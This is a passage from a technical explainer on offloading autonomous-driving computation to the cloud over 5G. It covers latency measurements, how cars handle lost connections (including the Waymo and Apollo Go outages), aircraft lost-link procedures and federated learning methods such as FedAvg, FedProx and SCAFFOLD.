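Typical speeds can be much lower. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (Zhang, Sleder and colleagues, 2026) reports that uploads on American 5G networks stayed below 40 megabits per second in 90 percent of measurements, below 20 in 80 percent and below 10 in almost 70 percent. Downloads were 8 to 15 times faster, because operators design networks for phone users, who mostly receive data. Sending one frame of features at 10 megabits per second takes a quarter of a second.

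Stronger compression helps but reduces accuracy. In the same study, compressing camera images made a detector worse at finding objects, especially pedestrians and motorcycles. Thinning out lidar scans affected detection of pedestrians and traffic cones most. The test used only 81 recorded scenes, but its results are consistent with those for compressed features, where detection of small objects also worsened most.

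When Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles in the same cell upload lidar data at the same time, each received about half as much radio capacity as a vehicle uploading alone, and the median delay more than doubled.

### How long the round trip takes

In the New York calculation, the uplink, routing and downlink together take 5 milliseconds over 5G-Advanced and about 10 over ordinary 5G. Measured round trips are longer. Fezeu and colleagues found an average of 36.6 milliseconds between their car and an Amazon server in the same area. The radio part alone can exceed the assumed 1 millisecond. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) derives about 3.5 milliseconds in each direction from measurements of a fast commercial 5G network.

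The most detailed figures for small messages come from *CICV5G* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded more than 300,000 exchanges between a car and a cloud server at a Tongji University test site. The car sent its position, speed and heading, and the server replied. In the urban and main-road zones, where coverage was good, the average round trip took 17 to 21 milliseconds, and 90 percent of exchanges finished within 25 milliseconds. Driving speed made almost no difference up to 80 kilometres per hour.

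Those averages are good enough for many uses, but late answers are far more common than the target allows. Between 0.11 and 1.27 percent of exchanges took 100 milliseconds or more, and the slowest took 694 milliseconds. At ten requests a second, that is about 40 to 460 late answers an hour, even before adding the server's inference time, compared with the 0.36 that Parsa and colleagues allow. Long delays were up to 180 times as common with a weak signal as with a strong one. In a rural zone that the site's private network covered badly, 61 percent of exchanges took at least 100 milliseconds at just 10 kilometres per hour, including reconnection time.

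Camera images are harder to deliver on time than small messages. When Fezeu and colleagues streamed lightly compressed video from one front camera, 29.2 percent of frames took more than 100 milliseconds to arrive and be decoded. A modern video codec, H.265, cut this to 0.487 percent, which is still nearly 500 times the one-in-100,000 target. With three cameras, 13 percent of frames were late. A full 360-degree view would presumably delay more frames.

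Experiments with remote driving show how much delay the rest of the system can add. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median of 190 milliseconds from camera to operator's screen on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg, and 498 milliseconds for the complete loop, even though the car was standing still. A neural network needs no screen or steering wheel, so its total delay should be lower. But the camera and video encoder still take time, and 5 milliseconds for sensing looks optimistic when a camera running at 30 frames a second produces a new image only every 33 milliseconds.

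### Handovers

A moving car also has to switch from one cell to the next, which takes time that the New York calculation does not include. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) puts a typical handover at 80 to 120 milliseconds, about all the time available for an immediate reaction.

Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, recorded 48,426 handovers on drives covering more than 15,000 kilometres in the United States, or roughly 150 an hour on each operator's network. The handovers tended to come in bunches, with a median gap of 3 to 7 seconds. If one in 100 made an answer late, handovers alone would cause about 1.5 misses an hour, four times the total that Parsa and colleagues permit.

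A handover can leave the phone with a slower connection. Upload and download speeds fell after 40 to 50 percent of switches between cells of the same generation. Up to a quarter of some types of handover were "ping-pong" switches, in which the phone soon returned to the cell it had just left. Fezeu and colleagues found that these often happened while their car was turning, which is a bad time for a remote answer to be late.

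In Minneapolis, the average network delay for a video frame rose from 48 to 89 milliseconds during a handover and then fell to 42. Several handovers close together had a much larger effect. In one case, the delay grew from 0.1 to 4 seconds as the upload speed collapsed. Such episodes could last more than 30 seconds, causing long runs of misses that an average miss rate does not show.

*TARMM* (2026) tested edge computing on a 5G network inside a university building. It found short but severe delays and lost packets during handovers even with very little traffic, so congestion does not explain all such problems.

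A second connection can help. Fezeu and colleagues switched between T-Mobile and Verizon as conditions changed, which kept video delay below 100 milliseconds except when the upload speed dropped suddenly. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, 2026) sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units in Modena. The roadside link was faster for 96.7 percent of the packets they compared, but 5G had to fill gaps in its coverage. A city would therefore need many roadside units before a car could rely on them.

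### The case for using the cloud

Remote computers are fast enough to make up for a good deal of network delay. In *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), NVIDIA's H100 data-centre processor ran a family of object detectors 4 to 19 times as fast as the embedded Jetson Orin. Within a 150-millisecond limit, the Orin could run a detector that scored 40.2 percent on the COCO photographs, while the H100 could run one that scored 51.2 percent and return the result in 117 milliseconds, including transfer time.

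That result assumes an upload speed of 200 megabits per second and a round trip of 12 milliseconds. With T-Mobile's averages from Minneapolis, the same detector would take about 205 milliseconds and exceed the limit. A smaller detector that scored 47.2 percent would take about 140 milliseconds, so offloading could still improve detection on a real network, at least on average. The car could use its own result whenever the remote one was late. The paper proposes using the cloud this way, with a version of each function always running on board.

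The economic argument depends on sharing processors among cars that are mostly parked. An H100 cost about $40,000 to buy in 2024 but $2.49 an hour to rent. But data can cost much more than computing. The paper's estimate of $3.88 an hour for computing and data together is based on a low international data price. At American consumer prices, sending 50 megabits per second costs $16.88 an hour, or about $6,200 a year for a car driven an hour a day. This would use up much of the saving from doing without even the $8,500-a-year on-board hardware that Parsa and colleagues assume for the largest models. A carmaker buying data for a whole fleet could probably negotiate a far lower price.

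Parsa and colleagues find that offloading saves the most money for the models least able to meet the deadline. Compact networks can return results from an edge server in time, but their on-board hardware costs only about $400 a year, so there is little to save. Vision-language-action models offer the largest savings but cannot yet meet the 100-millisecond budget. With the 300-millisecond budget, the car still needs its own hardware for immediate reactions. The cost comparison leaves out that hardware, so it overstates the saving.

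The cloud is best suited to tasks for which a slightly old answer is still useful. If a remote model detects that roadworks 200 metres ahead have closed a lane, the answer is almost as useful after the car has moved another 5 metres. The same delay matters a lot when a cyclist swerves in front of the car. Uploading recordings for training can wait until the car is parked.

A car can also follow a planned path despite some delay. At Tongji University, a cloud server planned the path of a real car, while the car controlled its own steering and speed. On an urban circuit, the largest sideways error was 20.75 centimetres, compared with 20.08 when the car planned its own path. With added delays of 500 to 700 milliseconds, the car stayed within 7 centimetres of its path on straight sections, but the error reached 65 centimetres on curves. These tests measured how closely the car kept to its path.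 Avoiding a pedestrian who steps into the road would leave much less room for delay.

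## What happens when the connection is lost

Sometimes an answer from a remote computer never arrives. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 14 metres each second it waits, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. The best response depends on what has failed.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | How to detect it | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | Several regular test messages in a row get no reply | Continue with on-board functions, or use them to reach a safe place and stop |
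| Intermittent loss | Gaps appear in the message numbering, and fewer answers arrive on time | Follow the last valid path until it expires, then use on-board functions until the link has been steady for some time |
| Stale answers | The time stamp is older than the limit | Discard the answer |
| Overloaded service | Test messages return promptly, but real answers take longer and longer | Send fewer requests and do not repeat unanswered ones immediately |
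| Regional outage | The operator sees many cars drop out together | Clear junctions and traffic lanes using on-board functions |

If the link is intermittent, the car should be slower to resume using remote answers than it was to stop. Otherwise it could switch back and forth between two planners whose plans differ, for example on which side to pass a parked van.

Resending requests makes an overload worse. A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second falls behind if it receives 1,100. If the cars then resend every unanswered request, the queue grows faster, and the server uses its capacity on answers that will be out of date when they arrive.

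A single car cannot distinguish a regional outage from a fault in its own radio, so its response must still be acceptable if every other car in the district responds the same way at the same moment.

### Safeguards on board

Four safeguards can contain all these failures: an expiry time on each remote answer, an on-board check, a local fallback and a minimal risk condition.

The car needs a reliable measure of an answer's age to tell whether it has expired. The car can label each upload with the time on its own clock, and the server can copy that label into its answer. The car then subtracts the label from the current time, so its clock doesn't have to match the server's. The expiry time should be longer for advice about a closed lane than for a cyclist's position.

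The car needs to check even a fresh answer against its own sensors, because a pedestrian may have stepped into its path since the cameras took the image.

A local fallback is an on-board function that keeps the vehicle safe when the remote function is late or missing. It has to be running before the link fails because loading a neural network can take several seconds, as it did on the computers used to test DS-Net.

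If the fallback cannot complete the journey, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it can wait for help. This usually means stopping, preferably away from traffic.

### A car that asks the cloud for advice

The August 2026 study *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* tested most of these safeguards on a simulated Tesla. The system uses separate models instead of splitting a single network. A small vision-language model and an object detector run on board, and a larger model in the cloud, GPT-5 mini, recommends manoeuvres.

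The on-board vision-language model examines short clips from the front camera, at most one a second. The detector checks whether the road users it finds are in the car's planned lane. Fixed rules turn the combined result into "proceed", "slow" or "stop". The car requests advice from the cloud when it starts, when a hazard becomes more urgent, and every three seconds while the hazard lasts. When there is no hazard, it sends a request every ten seconds.

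Ordinary software on board decides whether to use the cloud's advice:

- A request expires after 5 seconds, and the car does not automatically resend it.
- The car discards advice if the cloud model rates its own confidence below 0.60.
- Advice is valid for at most 2 seconds, or 5 for a lane change. The cloud can set a shorter limit but not a longer one.
- Before changing lanes, the car checks that the new lane exists, runs in the same direction and is clear for 20 metres ahead and 10 behind.
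- Emergency braking starts when an obstacle is within 5 metres or 1.5 seconds of a collision, whatever either model recommends.

A lane change that has already begun can continue for up to 8 seconds after the advice expires, at no more than 4 metres per second. This is sensible because a car that stopped halfway would block two lanes. The on-board system can still halt the manoeuvre if it detects a new moving hazard.

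The expiry rule's 2-second and 5-second limits start when the cloud generates its advice, not when the cameras take the images. An answer can take nearly 5 seconds to arrive, so a lane change could begin almost 10 seconds after the images it was based on were taken. At the test speed of 11 metres per second, the car could have travelled about 110 metres by then. The check for a clear lane reduces this danger, but counting from the time of the images would be safer.

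The first experiment compared three versions of the car, each in 40 runs across four situations. Both versions with cloud access completed all 40 runs. The version without cloud access, the study's closest approximation to a complete loss of connection, completed 30. It failed all ten runs with roadworks, where it stopped before the closed lane and never went round, though it did not hit anything.

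A later experiment added network problems to the roadworks test. The moderate setting added an average delay of 500 milliseconds, and the severe setting added 1,000 milliseconds and lost 10 percent of messages. The "periodic" car requested advice about every three seconds and had no vision-language model on board, while the "risk-adaptive" car used the full system. Each row in the table covers 20 runs.

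| Network | Car | Passed the roadworks | Emergency braking | Average time to change lane (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Periodic | 18 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Normal | Risk-adaptive | 17 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Moderate | Periodic | 16 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Moderate | Risk-adaptive | 17 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Severe | Periodic | 13 | 17 | 7.5 |
| Severe | Risk-adaptive | 13 | 5 | 11.2 |

On the severe network, both cars passed the roadworks equally often, but the periodic car needed emergency braking more than three times as often. It depended on the cloud for every decision except emergency braking, so when a response was late, it kept driving towards the closure. The risk-adaptive car could slow down by itself. It also made 45 percent fewer requests over the whole experiment, which would help prevent an overload in a large fleet.

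The braking figures exaggerate the difference in safety. The study did not count emergency braking if the on-board or cloud model had already ordered equally hard braking, and the on-board model gave the risk-adaptive car more chances to brake hard without being counted. In nine of its 13 failed runs, the risk-adaptive car mostly or fully avoided the closure but did not get past it within 30 seconds, often because the on-board system still reported roadworks.

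The emergency brake also received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, which no real sensor can provide. The simulation included no pedestrians, traffic lights or bad weather, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the system is safe on real roads.

### Planning a route by radio coverage

A vehicle can avoid some lost connections by choosing a different route. *Radio-Coverage-Aware Path Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (Baruffa, Rugini and colleagues, 2025) adds radio coverage to two standard route-finding methods, Dijkstra's algorithm and A*. These methods normally find the shortest route, but the paper's versions also penalize stretches of road or airspace where the signal is weak.

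Suppose a 5-kilometre route has no signal for 1 kilometre, while a 5.6-kilometre route has coverage throughout. If each kilometre without a signal counts double, the shorter route scores 6 and the longer one 5.6, so the route planner chooses the longer one. A small enough penalty would reverse the choice. In simulations, Baruffa and colleagues increased the vehicles' coverage while adding only a little distance.

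The method depends on an accurate coverage map. A map made on an ordinary day will not predict a power cut or a network fault. The planner also chooses each vehicle's route separately, so it could send a whole fleet into the same well-covered cell and overload it.

### How often both systems fail

Suppose a computer is unavailable 0.001 percent of the time, or about 5 minutes a year, and a link is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly 9 hours. If a function needs both, it works only when both are available:

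unavailable share = 1 − (0.99999 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00101, or about 0.1 percent

The link accounts for almost all of this, so a better computer would hardly help.

Now suppose that either is enough, because the function can run on the computer or over the link on a remote server that is always available. It then fails only when the computer and the link are down together. If their failures are independent, the calculation is:

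unavailable share = 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001, or one part in 100 million

That is about a third of a second a year. It also assumes that the system switches instantly and that either option can do the whole job.

Failures of the computer and the link are not independent if both rely on the same power supply. Suppose the computer is an edge server on the same street as the mobile-phone mast, and one 5-minute power cut a year stops both. The power cut accounts for nearly all of the computer's downtime and a small part of the link's, so their individual figures stay the same. But they are now down together for at least 5 minutes a year, or 0.00095 percent of the time, which is about 950 times the earlier result.

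An on-board computer runs on the vehicle's own battery, so a local power cut does not stop it. That makes it a much better backup when the link is lost than a second computer in the same neighbourhood. It can still fail together with the remote service for other reasons, such as a faulty software update sent to both.

The effect of lost connections on a fleet depends on how many cars lose them at the same time. If 1,000 cars each independently lose their connection 0.1 percent of the time, one car on average is offline at any moment, and a small recovery team can cope. A regional outage with the same yearly average could disconnect all 1,000 for an afternoon.

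### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote human operator for advice, though the car still drives itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company says a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for an answer while traffic built up around them.

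Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside assistance. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers moved it in the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

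According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The agency also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

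Waymo's account suggests that its remote assistance service was overloaded while the cars' onboard driving inference kept working. Fortune (2025) quotes the vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The mobile network may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted cellular service, but Waymo blames only the remote assistance backlog.

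Even a small shortage of operators can cause long waits. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator. These figures are hypothetical because Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has for each car.

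The power cut caused the cars to send more requests for help and also affected some of Waymo's own facilities. Because of the problems at its facilities, Waymo had already started recalling cars to its depots at about 3 p.m.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should reduce the load on its operators, but each car still has to receive the update. If the power cut has also taken down the mobile network, the car must recognise the power cut by itself.

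### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. It was the largest stoppage of the year, and its cause seems to have been outside the cars. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026), and a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind.

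The most specific explanation comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It also says that the emergency buttons and screens in the cars failed to bring effective help. One passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) is consistent with a lost connection. The car's screen showed a message reporting a fault in the driving system and promising staff in five minutes, but an operator later told the passenger that the network had failed.

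Baidu had not published the cause by early September, so nobody outside the company can be certain which service failed. If the press explanation is right, the fault began in the cloud or in the connection to it, and the cars may have been able to drive on. In that case, a hundred cars became obstacles because of how they responded to losing the connection.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. It resumed in August in a few outlying districts, where traffic is lighter. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and started again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*).

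Robotaxis can also block city traffic for reasons unrelated to their connections. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. The obvious weakness in that case was in managing the fleet's charging.

### When a stopped car is a hazard

Stopping is a good response in a quiet side street or a parking bay, but it is much more dangerous on a fast road, just beyond a bend or in a tunnel. At 80 kilometres per hour, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 33 metres before braking and about 35 metres more before stopping on a dry road. If the stationary car comes into view only 50 metres ahead, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve.

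A stopped car can also block an ambulance or another robotaxi. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars in San Francisco were blocking each other. An operator may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately.

Smith, a legal scholar, wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. Under the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably better labeled level 3.

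A draft UN regulation leaves a similar gap. It would require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft by the engineering standards body SAE, points out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reaches one but stops in an unsafe place. Another comment, GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, found 19 references to remote functions in the UN text but a definition of only one function, remote termination.

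China has moved towards requiring cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. According to 凤凰网, the June 2026 draft of the country's mandatory safety standard requires the on-board system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. In Shanghai, operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

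To avoid stopping in a live lane, a car must be able to detect traffic, change lanes and find a safe place without a connection. Its on-board computer must therefore be powerful enough to do this alone, even if the car normally uses split inference.

### Lost links in the air

Operators of uncrewed aircraft plan for a lost link before take-off. The onboard autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and follows a stored route, so the flight can continue when the pilot on the ground can no longer send commands. Very short gaps in the link usually trigger no response. If a gap exceeds a set time, the aircraft begins its lost-link procedure.

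A small drone typically climbs to a preset height, flies back to its launch point and lands. Many autopilots can also make it hover or land where it is. A larger aircraft may fly to an agreed holding point and circle while its crew tries to restore the link, then continue to a chosen airfield and land automatically. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic control, can send code 7400, which means the aircraft has lost its control link. Controllers who know the stored plan can then keep other traffic out of its way. In San Francisco, by contrast, emergency dispatchers had to telephone Waymo and wait.

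An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, because an aeroplane needs air flowing over its wings for lift and a hovering drone uses up its battery. It has to keep flying until it can land. A drone 10 kilometres from home needs about 11 minutes to return at 15 metres per second, while a car that pulls over 200 metres ahead at 30 kilometres per hour needs 24 seconds. The drone's on-board systems therefore have to work without help for much longer than the car's, while navigating, avoiding obstacles and landing.

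If a neural network that locates the runway ran on an airport server and its output stopped reaching an airliner during the approach, the crew could break off the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. This would give them time to try again by other means or fly to another airport, but each go-around uses fuel, so they could not repeat it indefinitely.

A lost-link procedure can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and did not follow its programmed return procedure. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

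## How federated learning trains a shared model

Google researchers developed federated learning for mobile phones, which hold private text and photographs and are often offline. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described the basic algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Most of the vehicle research that Chellapandi and colleagues surveyed uses FedAvg.

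### Federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually in small batches and often with several passes over the data.
3. Each client returns its update and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and applies the result to the shared model.

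Averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the clients' new parameters, which is easier to write down:

w = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> ÷ n) × w<sub>k</sub>

Here w is the new value of the shared parameters, and w<sub>k</sub> is their value after client k's own training. Client k has n<sub>k</sub> examples, n is the total for all clients in the round, and Σ means the sum over those clients.

Suppose two cars take part. One has 900 motorway images, and its training sets a certain parameter to 0.2. The other has 100 images taken at night and sets the same parameter to 1.0. The server calculates:

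(900 ÷ 1,000) × 0.2 + (100 ÷ 1,000) × 1.0 = 0.28

The shared value is much closer to the one that suits motorway driving than to the one that suits night driving. Weighting both cars equally would give 0.6, but each night image would then count nine times as much as each motorway image.

Central training on all 1,000 images would also favour the motorway, but engineers who can see the images may notice that only a tenth show night driving and train on those more often. A federated server receives parameters and image counts, so it cannot easily distinguish a car with rare data from one with little data. Some defences against hostile clients discard unusual updates, which could remove the night car's contribution. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how differences in data affect training, warns that a single shared model can fit minority groups of clients poorly.

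In a real network, no single parameter represents night driving, and averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When both networks started from the same parameters, their average performed better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore starts every client in a round from the same model.

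Local training greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. In one test, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits that were evenly mixed among the clients. Reaching 99 percent accuracy took 626 rounds when clients calculated a single correction per round, but only 20 when they made five passes over their data in batches of ten. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, the same change reduced the number of rounds by much less, from 483 to 229.

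### Client drift

Cars rarely collect the same mix of data. A car in Arizona records little snow, and a taxi that works at night records little daylight. Data whose distribution differs from client to client is called non-IID. Many studies give each client a fixed set of examples, but *Sense4FL* (2025), a paper on federated object detection, treats a car's training data as depending on where it drives.

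Non-IID data causes client drift, in which each client's training pulls the model towards what suits that client alone. Suppose the motorway car's error is (w − 0.2)² and the night car's is 4(w − 1.0)², so that at the same distance from its best parameter value, the night car has four times the error. If the motorway error has 90 percent of the weight and the night error 10 percent, the weighted total is lowest when w is about 0.45.

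Federated averaging may never reach 0.45. If both cars train until their own error is as low as possible, they return 0.2 and 1.0 in every round, so the server always calculates 0.28. If each car instead takes one small step before the server averages, the shared value gradually approaches 0.45, but this takes many more rounds.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that drift can slow training even when every client joins every round and uses all its data. They also trained a simple classifier of handwritten characters on 100 simulated clients and counted the rounds it needed to reach 50% accuracy.

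| Passes over local data per round | Rounds with characters sorted among clients | Rounds with characters evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 83 |
| 5 | 428 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 6 |
| 20 | More than 1,000 | 4 |

With mixed data, extra local training saved almost all the communication. With sorted data, it made training slower.

### Correcting the drift

FedProx adds a penalty for moving far from the shared model. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), who proposed it in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, have each client minimise:

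error on its own data + (μ ÷ 2) × (distance from the shared model)²

The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-car example, a μ of 8 moves the final value from 0.28 to about 0.37, which is closer to the ideal 0.45. Training is slower, however, because each round now covers only 23 percent of the remaining distance to that final value. FedProx sends no extra data, but someone has to choose μ. The clients still drift if μ is too small and hardly learn if it is too large.

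SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each training step. A client normally follows its own gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a batch of its data calls for. SCAFFOLD also estimates the average gradient of all clients and adds the difference between that average and the client's usual gradient:

corrected gradient = client's gradient − client's usual gradient + average gradient of all clients

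If the two cars reached 0.45, their gradients would still point in opposite directions, but the corrections would cancel them and the cars would stay there. Each correction has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so SCAFFOLD roughly doubles the traffic to and from the server. Each client also has to store its usual gradient between rounds, and this could be badly out of date for a car that joins once a month.

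SCAFFOLD was faster than FedAvg in nearly all of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests with the character classifier. But Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) argue in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* that it usually does no better than FedAvg on deep networks. SCAFFOLD's correction relies on gradients from the previous round, which are useful only if gradients change slowly as the parameters move. In their tests on small image networks, gradients changed faster as training went on, and SCAFFOLD's estimates became less accurate.

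The evidence for FedProx is also mixed. Li and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg when clients differed greatly. Some of that gain may come from another feature of FedProx, which accepts unfinished work from slow clients. Karimireddy and colleagues found FedProx slower than FedAvg, but they used one fixed penalty and note that tuning the penalty could help. In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026), a study of language models, FedProx reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 19 to 34 percent compared with FedAvg. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that no method was best in all 16 settings, though FedProx came first in 7. None of these tests involved driving, so a carmaker would have to compare the methods on its own data, with plain FedAvg as the baseline.

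### Training more than one model

Clustered federated learning trains several shared models instead of one. In the method that Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, the server sends all the models to each client. The client tests them on its own data, trains the one with the lowest error and returns it. The server then averages the returned models separately for each group of clients that chose the same one. The motorway car and the night car could end up with separate models, at 0.2 and 1.0.

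With five models, each client downloads five times as much, and each model learns from fewer clients. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters, and *Your Data, My Model* (2024) found that a wrong choice made this method much less accurate than an alternative that does not need the number. Clusters also work less well for cars whose driving conditions vary. A car that commutes on the motorway by day and drives home in the dark needs two models and a reliable way to switch between them.

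In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*, Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026) reduce downloads by having a small network on each client select one model to fetch. On a handwriting benchmark, this cut total downloads by 83 percent compared with Ghosh and colleagues' method and raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The server could instead group clients by comparing their updates, but it would have to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

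Personalised federated learning gives each client its own version of the model. FedRep, the method in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), averages the layers that turn raw input into features but keeps the final layers on each client. *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) describes another method, Ditto, which trains a complete personal model alongside the shared one and penalises large differences between them. Ditto therefore needs extra computing and storage on each client.

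Personalisation works well when a client's future data resembles its past data. A driver-monitoring system, for example, can learn how one person usually sits and looks around. Personalising an object detector is riskier, because if a car has spent three years in Florida, its personal final layers have never trained on snow, even if thousands of other cars have. The manufacturer would also have to validate thousands of different models.

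### How much data crosses the network

A model with 50 million parameters, stored at 4 bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. A client that joins all 100 rounds of training downloads 20 gigabytes and uploads another 20. SCAFFOLD would double both figures, and clustering with five models would raise the download to 100 gigabytes.

In a large fleet, few cars would join every round. If the server picks 1,000 of 100,000 cars each time, the average car joins one round in 100 and transfers 200 megabytes each way. The upload takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds at 10 megabits per second, which is practical for a parked car.

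Twenty gigabytes is about a thousandth of the raw data a car may produce in a day, but companies upload only selected recordings. At 10 megabits per second, 20 gigabytes holds about four and a half hours of video, so a company that needs only a few short clips from each car could send less data by collecting the clips.

Several methods can shrink the upload. The table applies them to the same 50-million-parameter model.

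| What the client uploads | Per round | Over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter, in 32 bits | 200 MB | 20 GB |
| Every parameter, in 8 bits | 50 MB | 5 GB |
| The largest 1% of changes, with their positions | 4 MB | 400 MB |
| Adapters equal to 1% of the model | 2 MB | 200 MB |
| Adapters equal to 0.1% of the model | 0.2 MB | 20 MB |

Using 8 bits rounds each number more coarsely. Sending only the largest changes leaves out most of the update, so clients usually save the remainder and add it to their next one. Sending fewer changes reduces the download less than the upload because different clients change different parameters. If 100 clients each sent changes to a random 1 percent of the parameters, about 63 percent of the shared model's parameters would change.

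Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a client trains while the original model stays fixed. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million parameters, LoRA might add two tables of numbers, one 1,000 by 4 and the other 4 by 1,000. Multiplying the tables gives a correction for the whole layer, but the client trains and sends only 8,000 numbers, 0.8 percent of the layer's parameter count. Every client must already have the original model.

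With LoRA, each car's correction is the product of two tables, so averaging the tables separately can give the wrong correction. Suppose one car's tables hold just the numbers 2 and 3, for a correction of 6, and another's hold 4 and 1, for a correction of 4. The average correction is 5, but averaging the tables separately gives 3 and 2, which multiply to 6. The server can avoid this error by averaging the products, but the result may no longer fit into tables of the same size.

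*FLAD* (Xiang, Zhi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on federated training of driving models, states that LoRA changes only 0.1 to 1 percent of a large language model's parameters. A small image network may need a larger share, and adapters may be too limited to teach it something very different from its original training.

Clients can also send a model's outputs instead of its parameters. In one scheme that Chellapandi and colleagues describe, cars share the boxes their networks draw around objects, the server averages them, and the cars train their networks to match the averages. The amount of data sent depends on the number of images, not the size of the model. The cars need a common set of images because averaging boxes from different scenes would give a meaningless result.

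*FedE2E* (2026) uses only one round. It combines four separately trained driving models through distillation, and the combined model drove better in simulation than any of the four. For the 200-megabyte model, a single round would cut the upload from 20 gigabytes to 200 megabytes, but clients would have no later rounds to correct a poor result.

### Slow and missing clients

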